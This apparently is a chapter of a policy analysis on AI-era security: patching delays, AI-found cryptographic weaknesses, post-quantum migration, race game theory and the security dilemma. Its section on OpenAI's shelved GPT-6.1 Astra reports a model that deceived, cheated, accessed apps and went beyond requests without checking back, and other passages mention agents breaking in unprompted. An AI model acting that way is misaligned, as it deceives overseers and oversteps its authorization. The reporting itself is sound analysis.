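A proof covers only the claim that the computer checked. For one library that supports RISC-V, a type of chip, the proof shows that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once.

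#### How slowly repairs arrive

A fix helps only after someone has found the flaw, a maintainer has accepted the fix and users have installed it. Suppose defenders find 80% of the dangerous flaws in a program before attackers do, maintainers fix 90% of those, and half the users have installed the fixes when attacks begin. A user who has installed them avoids 72% of the danger, but the average user avoids only 36%. Finding every flaw before attackers do would raise the average to 45%, while getting everyone to install the existing fixes would raise it to 72%.

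AI has helped most with finding software flaws, but installing the patches may be the larger problem. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that hackers were already known to exploit. After a year, 8% were still open. Mass attacks on such flaws typically began within five days. AI has since made attacks easier to write, and hospitals and factories have probably not sped up their patching as much.

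The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 roundtable blamed the slow adoption of AI in defense on organizational and regulatory obstacles more than technical ones. Analysts already had more alerts than they could handle, and new tools had to satisfy compliance rules and work with old systems. The participants also thought attackers had gained little from AI. That view is now out of date, but the obstacles they described mostly involve people and budgets, which change more slowly.

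They also expected attackers to shift from exploiting flawed code to deceiving people as patching improved. Even a party with flawless software could then still be deceived by a convincing phone call from someone posing as a colleague.

Volunteers who maintain open-source code can become a bottleneck in fixing bugs. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because they were receiving so many worthless AI-written ones. Better models write better reports, but someone still has to decide whether a proposed repair will break anything. Machine-checked proofs reduce that work, though people must still judge whether each proof addresses the right question.

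Some systems have no maintainer. In December 2023, two years after the discovery of a severe flaw in the logging component Log4j, the security company Veracode found that almost a third of the applications using it contained a version that Log4j's developers had stopped supporting in 2015. Many home and office routers also stay in use for years after the manufacturer stops issuing patches. Chinese state hackers used hundreds of such routers in the United States to disguise their attacks on American infrastructure, until the FBI removed the hackers' software under a court order announced in January 2024. Project Glasswing could find a new flaw in an abandoned router, but the owner might have no remedy except to throw it away.

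Within its own borders, a government could require manufacturers to support their routers for longer, pay people to replace old ones, or have internet providers block infected devices. It can't do the same for old routers in other countries, which an attacker can use just as well.

### A weakness in the encryption that everyone uses

Encryption hides messages from outsiders, and digital signatures prove who sent them. On most of the internet, both rely on mathematical problems thought to be too hard for any ordinary computer to solve, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore published "post-quantum" standards in August 2024 that rely on different mathematics.

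In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers find better attacks on a proposed signature method and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a more serious finding. Each company's researchers, working apart from the other's, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

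The US government already knew, and on December 2 the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), signed by seven other large technology companies, supported the advice the same day. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery. It also quotes the head of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, who after being briefed advised people to replace the two most common older types of public-key encryption.

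#### Whether to slow the research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had privately asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not broken commonly used encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. According to The New York Times, the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The agency has since pushed back on these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

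*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that researchers should tell the authorities about a dangerous weakness and allow time for repairs. But they should keep looking for weaknesses, because people learn to trust an encryption method by trying hard to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion, though the argument doesn't depend on that connection.

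The discoveries support Goldwasser on one point, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and others will probably find some as their models catch up. A pause by American laboratories would then give defenders less warning. The officials' fear is also reasonable, because the two companies' security may not keep out skilled government hackers, and stolen notes would save a rival time searching. Which danger is greater depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries without help, and nobody outside the laboratories has much evidence about that.

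Careful disclosure is easier here than with most software flaws, where a patch can reveal the flaw. The fix for these weaknesses was already public, so the government could tell everyone to adopt it without explaining what was wrong with the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common encryption.

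Secrecy harms outsiders because they can't check the findings for themselves. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that anyone can check some attacks by running the code, while others need experts to examine what the researchers have proved. Outsiders could do neither in December. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), investors sold Bitcoin and bought shares in security companies as they tried to work out what the warnings meant. Chinese officials have a harder problem, because they can't rule out that the NSA will use the new findings to read Chinese messages while it helps American companies to upgrade. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It once kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and that tool later helped spread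 NotPetya.

#### Why replacing a standard takes many parties

A browser and a website can use a new encryption method only if both support it. If a bank adopts a method that a customer's old phone does not support, the bank must keep the old method available or turn the customer away. Changing the certificates that websites use to prove their identity also requires the companies that issue them, browser makers and website owners to all be ready.

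Replacing a weak method that everyone shares has been slow before. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method that certificates relied on, was weaker than its designers had intended, but the major browsers did not stop accepting certificates that used it until 2017.

The current move to post-quantum encryption is going faster. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a million websites from 11 places around the world. By March 2026, nearly half of the sites used a post-quantum method of agreeing on encryption keys by default, with no measurable loss of speed. Two companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70% of this progress because they upgraded the sites they serve without waiting for each owner to act. Government sites and sites that owners manage themselves lagged. National plans had little visible effect, and their deadlines differ, with Australia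 aiming to finish by 2030 and Britain by 2035.

Post-quantum protection for website identity is further behind. Cloudflare reports post-quantum protection for the keys in 73% of human connections to its network, but those connections still use the older kind of certificate, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for the full upgrade from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027.

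Nobody is in charge of Bitcoin, for example, so its users would have to agree on any new signature method, and each owner would then have to move their own coins to it. People who have lost their keys can't move their coins, so a change in the rules would have to either freeze those coins or leave them open to future theft.

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A party that upgrades its encryption next year will protect the messages it sends from then on, but nothing it does to its own systems will protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

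Even so, this case is weaker evidence for agreements between governments than it first appears. Many parties have to act, but most of them want to, and two private companies did more than any national plan. The case resembles the airline game when screening is cheap, because each party gains by upgrading if it expects its partners to do the same. A common standard and a believable deadline may be enough for that, without inspections or penalties. Governments do need to agree on which methods to accept, and China has begun to develop its own post-quantum standards. A bank that trades both in China and elsewhere may have to support two sets of standards, though a weakness in one might leave the other intact. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, makes the related point that the ability to switch methods quickly is a better measure of readiness than confidence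 in any one method.

Green argued in July, before the December disclosures, that AI had become good at testing encryption at a fortunate time, because the world was choosing new methods and the weak candidates might fail before many people depended on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is good news only if some of the new methods survive.

### The UN norm and its record

States have agreed not to attack some of these systems. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended 11 norms for peacetime. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate its obligations under international law. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the report, and every UN member endorsed the norms again in 2021. The norms are voluntary, and no body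 inspects compliance or punishes violations.

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2018, Western governments publicly blamed Russia for the 2017 NotPetya malware attack and imposed sanctions. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, but Russia denies responsibility and none of the officers has stood trial. In February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems across Europe. Operators in Germany, which was not a party to the war, lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines.

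The norm's wording may allow states to prepare for attacks. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed software in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose. In October 2025, China accused the NSA of hacking the center that keeps its national time, on which Chinese communications, finance and power supplies depend. If these accusations are true, China and the United States have both broken into infrastructure that the norm is meant to protect. Neither would necessarily have violated it, because hidden software does no damage until someone uses it.

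Nobody can count the attacks the norm may have prevented, but it has given governments a shared standard to cite when they accuse one another. Without it, the victims of NotPetya would have had a weaker complaint. The norm covers only intentional damage by states, so it doesn't apply to a faulty update like CrowdStrike's or a break-in by an AI agent that nobody told to attack.

States also have a selfish reason not to attack shared systems, since the damage may spread back to them, as it did when NotPetya hit Rosneft. AI could weaken that reason if it lets attackers recognize a target and spare everyone else. However, the 2026 testing incidents, in which models mistook real companies for simulated ones, suggest that such precision is not yet reliable.

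## Race pressure, and how defenses can add to it

Race pressure creates risk through a party's own decisions, unlike an attack on shared infrastructure, which comes from outside and which a good enough defense could in principle stop. A government or company that fears falling behind a rival may shorten its tests, release a system it doesn't fully trust, or move people from safety research to other work. In the earlier formula, this raises a, the probability that the party itself causes a catastrophe, and d has no effect on a. If a is 10%, a party that could stop all harm from others would still face a 10% risk, which would rise to 20% if race pressure doubled a.

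Nothing forces a party to hurry, however. It can refuse, and what that costs depends on its rivals.

### How a race wears down safety

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

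Every team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable e measures hostility: when it is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. The better odds raise its expected payoff by about 0.01, while the added danger lowers it by only about 0.005, because the team wins just half the time and its own precautions matter only if it wins. So it makes the cut, the other team does the same, and both keep cutting until s is 0.5. At that point the winner's AI fails half the time, so winning is worth only half as much, and another small cut would lose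 each team as much as it gained.

The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team still has an even chance of winning. The payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept all their precautions.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap between them. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, because the weaker one could match its score only by dropping every precaution, and an AI that is certain to fail is worth nothing. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If the teams were equally capable, the winner would take no precautions. If each team instead valued a rival's success half as much as its own (a hostility of 0.5), the stronger team could raise its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team could match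 its score with a safety level of 0.3, but would gain nothing, because its own success would be worth twice as much to it as its rival's but only half as likely.

The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
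| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, hostility halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability twice as important (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less hostility makes it safer. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

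The risk is lowest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk, as the last two rows show. Armstrong and colleagues therefore thought that secrecy might sometimes help, though they warned that it could also make agreements harder to reach.

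### Models that change the result

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the outcome. The race's "decisiveness" determines how much a lead counts. By their formula, a team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

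Luck also changes how information affects safety. Two states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically cut safety when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, with little room for luck, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Their example is the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations, but the American government didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb. Germany turned out to be far behind. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the subject, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known this.

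Two states may also disagree about whether they are in a race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c to the shared danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

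A country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 12. The payoffs to one country are then as follows.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 8 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 50 | 38 |

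With the danger set at 8, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does. With the danger set at 20, it is a coordination game like the one the two airlines faced, and neither country wants to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, since a payoff of 50 is better than 38. A greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. The model assumes that both governments agree about the size of the danger, but real governments may not.

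Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in a game where two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, both racing and a slower, safe pace are stable, and if it is high, only the slower pace is. In one intermediate example where the rival never slows down, the leader earns 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, and that small loss is enough to keep it racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. That is a reason to doubt the earlier case for secrecy, which came from a model where each team chooses only once and cannot respond to the others.

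*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. The logic is clearest for a party that is certain its rival will go ahead. If the same catastrophe would hit it either way, the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back, while coming first still brings a prize. The two results differ mainly over whether one party's restraint can change what the other does. If it can, a larger catastrophe gives each party more reason to slow down.

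Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify race pressure by modeling three laboratories that take AI from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three followed the pace that is best for them jointly, it would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Near the racing speed, one more month of delay would remove about 6% of the total hazard. Impatience and disregard for the harm to rivals would explain why a laboratory passes up a reduction of about half a percent, but not one that large. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the prize.

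The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the assumed speed. The calculation therefore can't prove that laboratories are under this much pressure, but it is more useful for comparing responses. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to 53.6% if they go on racing. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

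A race also leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes safe development as keeping the most capable AI within the range that people know how to control. Safety research extends this range and increasingly relies on AI labor. A developer that hurries from one model to the next gets less of that labor at each stage, so it is betting that it can learn to control its models with fewer resources than a slower developer would have.

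### How strong the pressure is in practice

Some of the evidence for race pressure comes from what people at the companies say and do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to safety researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, though long hours don't necessarily mean less safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could produce a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. By 2025 he favored winning that race, but in September 2026 he called for the leading developers to slow down together, and other heads of laboratories soon backed the call. They would have no reason to ask for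 this if they wanted to go faster for its own sake.

#### What players chose in Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, from the same series as Robot Insurgency, tested how people advising an American president might react to a rival's crash program. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company, which believed its own AI had reached AGI, wanted direct government support.

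Many wanted to speed up American development, often through capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about the larger strategy. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Belief in a large first-mover advantage led people to favor more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

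Everyone had the same briefing, so the pressure depended heavily on what each person already believed about the prize and the danger. The exercise could not show how people would react to doubts about whether China was racing, because the scenario settled that in its first minutes. But participants wanted better ways to judge the technical claims they were given. Girven, who described the series for RAND, also lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs.

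Secrecy would make such judgments harder in a real crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race encourages secrecy and discourages public debate about the risks. It also warns that officials who found falling behind unacceptable might come to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI.

#### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked for without checking back. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, but there is no sign that a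 regulator forced the decision.

OpenAI gave up a product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI still had something new to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and the company had released two other models the week before. Its rivals carried on, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. By early December, that model was at the top of the index that Raschka used. OpenAI's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came out in November, and it cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

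The decision is good evidence that a company can resist the pressure while releasing models very quickly, but weaker evidence about how a company would handle a longer delay. OpenAI lost less than two months, and a company that expected to lose two years, or its place in the market, might choose differently. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't by itself stop a developer from using it internally, which could speed up work on the next one.

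#### Whether China is racing for the same goal

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies that focus on applications and have little or no connection to the military. It argues that Americans helped create the race by assuming one existed and restricting China's access to chips. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on the most advanced models and China on spreading AI through its economy. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI.

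Other evidence suggests that the goals overlap. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both said they are aiming for AGI, and a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. Chinese companies may also concentrate on applications because they lack the chips to compete at the frontier. If so, their priorities could change as their chip supply improves.

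A company's ambition to build AGI is very different from a $200 billion government program with a deadline. But in the game that Abraham and colleagues describe, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to, even without proof that the rival is doing so. The rival can then cite that acceleration as the reason for its own program.

### The security dilemma

Defenses can add to this kind of suspicion. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If those states respond by arming, the first state may end up worse off than before, even though nobody wanted a conflict.

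Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage. One measure is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it must spend 80 cents, it can offset a rival's $100 million with $80 million. If the rival treats that spending as a threat, it needs only $64 million to respond, and the amounts shrink with every round. If the state must instead spend $1.20 per dollar, the amounts grow to $120 million and then $144 million.

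The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state can't use a fortress to attack a neighbor's capital, so building one reveals something about its intentions. Building a tank division reveals less, because the state could use it either to repel an invasion or to start one.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The two look alike** | The most dangerous case, since even peaceful states must arm in ways that threaten others | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure without endangering each other |
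| **They can be told apart** | A peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys, but aggression may still pay | The safest case, in which states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Defenses against AI fall into different parts of this table. Air filters, masks, spare transformers and offline backups are close to the safest case, because a rival can recognize them and they are little use in an attack. AI that searches for software flaws is much harder to classify, because the same list of flaws can be used for repairs or for attacks. This is why Project Glasswing might worry Chinese officials. Developing a stronger model to defend against a rival's models is even harder to distinguish from trying to win the race.

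### Missile defense and the ABM Treaty

A shield that threatens nobody by itself can still alarm a rival that relies on being able to retaliate, because the shield may be most useful after its owner strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one of them also has 100 interceptors that never miss. If the other country attacked first with all its missiles, 900 would get through. But if the country with the interceptors attacked first and destroyed 90% of its rival's missiles, it could stop the remaining 100.

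The Soviet Union began building a missile defense around Moscow in the 1960s. American officials didn't know how far it would expand, and some analysts mistook a new air-defense system near Tallinn for a second missile defense. In 1967 the United States announced a limited missile defense, which it said was mainly to protect against China. The United States was also developing missiles that carried several warheads, a fairly cheap way to overwhelm interceptors. The first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in 1970, and the Soviet Union soon followed with similar weapons.

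In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States finished a base in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, arguing that the country needed protection against attacks by terrorists and states with small arsenals. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to the American withdrawal.

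People still disagree about what to conclude from this history. Supporters of the treaty think that missile defense drove both sides to build more warheads, and that limiting it made agreements on offensive weapons possible. Critics point out that the number of Soviet strategic warheads roughly quadrupled between 1972 and the late 1980s, although the treaty kept defenses small throughout. They add that the United States and Russia agreed to large cuts in May 2002, five months after Bush gave notice of withdrawal, and again in 2010. Military planners also had reasons besides missile defense to want several warheads on each missile, since this let them hit more targets for the same money.

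Neither argument is decisive. Soviet forces might have grown even faster without the treaty, and the end of the Cold War was a major reason for the later cuts. The United States has built only 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. China had more to fear from them because its arsenal was much smaller. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024, but American missile defense is only one of several possible reasons for the buildup.

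The parallel for AI is a defense that would protect its owner from retaliation. If one country's networks became nearly impossible to break into while its rival's remained vulnerable, the first country could launch cyberattacks with little fear of suffering them in return. The rival might then look for another way to retaliate, or try to catch up before the gap became permanent. It would have less reason to worry if it could get the same protection, which is easier if software fixes are published than if they are kept secret.

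### The compound offense-defense balance

In 1998, the American political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs compared with the cost of the forces a defender needs. Even two countries don't have a single balance between them, because it depends on which one is attacking and what it is trying to achieve. A compound balance combines the balances for each country attacking the other.

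Imagine two countries, one on an open plain and one in the mountains. To seize half of the mountain country, the plains country would have to spend three times as much as the mountain country spends on defense, a ratio of 3, which favors defense. But the mountain country has designed its army for attack, and could seize half of the plains country by spending a sixth of what the plains country spends on defense, a ratio of 1/6. The compound balance is the product of the two ratios, 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below 1, it favors offense overall.

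The product can be rearranged into two ratios, one for each country, of what it would pay to attack to what it would pay to defend itself. If the product is below 1, attacking must be cheaper than defending for at least one of them. A country with excellent defenses may therefore still have a reason to strike first.

The plains country now builds walls that raise the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance rises to 3, and both countries do better by defending. But the coastal country has a secret stock of highly contagious germs, which it has never used because the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce travel between the plains and the coast, which makes such an attack much safer for the coastal country. If the compound balance between these two countries then falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4. By this measure,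 the walls have made the whole system more favorable to attack.

The average is questionable because it gives a border war and a pandemic equal weight. The story is also rather contrived. Walls against armies don't usually keep out germs, and the plains country might have solved its problem more easily by allying with the coastal one.

The mechanism is more plausible for computer networks. A country that isolated its networks well enough to survive any worm would no longer have to fear that a worm it released would spread back to it, as NotPetya did to Russia. Its isolation, a purely defensive measure that its neighbors could see, could then put them at greater risk.

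### Whether defenses make it easier to come second

The opposite argument is that good defenses reduce race pressure. A state hurries because it fears what a rival with more advanced AI could do to it. If it expected to survive coming second with its independence intact, it would have less reason to hurry and could be more careful.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however that development unfolds, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make the systems that AI depends on more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

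The models support the basic idea that defenses can ease race pressure by making it less harmful to lose. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, halving hostility, which is how much a team loses when its rival succeeds, lowered the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. In the game with a shared cost of 8, suppose that defenses raise the value of coming second from 40 to 65. A country that accelerates alone then gets 81.5, less than the 82.5 each country gets if both keep to the baseline. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and neither country needs the other's permission to build its defenses.

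If the defenses also reduce the damage from a catastrophe, so that the shared loss falls from 8 to 6, accelerating alone is worth 83.5 and the dilemma returns. People who feel protected take more risks, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races between states, finds that this can cancel out improvements in safety. In this example the two countries would still be better off with defenses, since each gets 76.5 when both accelerate, compared with 62 without them. A third country without those defenses would suffer as much from a catastrophe as before, and a catastrophe would be more likely than if the two had kept to the baseline.

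Defenses calm a race most when they protect a country more from a rival's success than from its own side's mistakes. A power grid that runs without the internet makes a country harder to blackmail, but it doesn't make a misaligned AI inside that country's government any less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience measures mostly protect against rivals in this way. Their counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces have a more ambiguous effect on a race, because a weapon that can disable a rival's drones after they attack may also be able to disable them beforehand.

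A rival must also believe that the defenses exist and that their owner will rely on them. If a government spends heavily on resilience while its companies keep building stronger models as fast as they can, the spending gives its rival little reason to slow down.

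## How much time defense buys

People who doubt that a party can protect itself indefinitely often still say that defense buys time. Whether it buys enough depends on three intervals: how long a dangerous capability stays with a few developers before the people a party fears can use it (the head start), how long protective measures take to reach most of those who need them (the rollout), and how long rivals take to reach an agreement (the talks). Defenses are ready in time if the head start is longer than the rollout. An agreement about that capability comes in time only if the talks finish before the head start ends or while the defenses still hold.

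All three intervals vary a great deal, as some past cases show.

| Interval | Case | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | From Claude Mythos Preview to a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3 | 5 months |
| Rollout | Organizations fix half of the flaws that hackers are already exploiting | 55 days |
| Rollout | Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, from the virus's published genome to the first approval | 11 months |
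| Rollout | Major browsers stop accepting SHA-1 certificates after researchers find the method weak | 12 years |
| Talks | Convention on reporting nuclear accidents, after Chernobyl | 5 months |
| Talks | ABM Treaty, from the opening of talks in November 1969 | 30 months |
| Talks | Partial ban on nuclear tests, from the opening of talks in 1958 | Almost 5 years |

A head start of five months gives organizations time to install most of their urgent patches, but it is too short to develop a vaccine or agree on most treaties. States agreed on the convention on nuclear accidents unusually quickly, but only after a disaster had happened, and it covers only the reporting of accidents.

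### Toner's adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the head start an "adaptation buffer". She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agreed that terrorists would try to use such AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thought trying to keep it from them indefinitely would fail and require more and more surveillance.

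Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching any given level of performance costs less. A policy aimed at the best models can therefore focus on a few huge computing clusters, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people and smaller computers each year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

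She would rather use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, get the newest models into security software before attackers have anything similar, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged this kind of adaptation to complement controls on what AI systems can do.

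The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when open-weight equivalents are released. Better testing and forecasting make it start earlier, and delaying those releases makes it end later. Suppose tests give four months' warning of a new hacking ability, and five more months pass between its first appearance and its arrival in an open-weight model. A defensive rollout that takes eight months will finish a month before the open-weight release if defenders start at the warning, but three months after it if they wait for the ability to appear. Toner believed that the buffer for biological weapons had already begun by early 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

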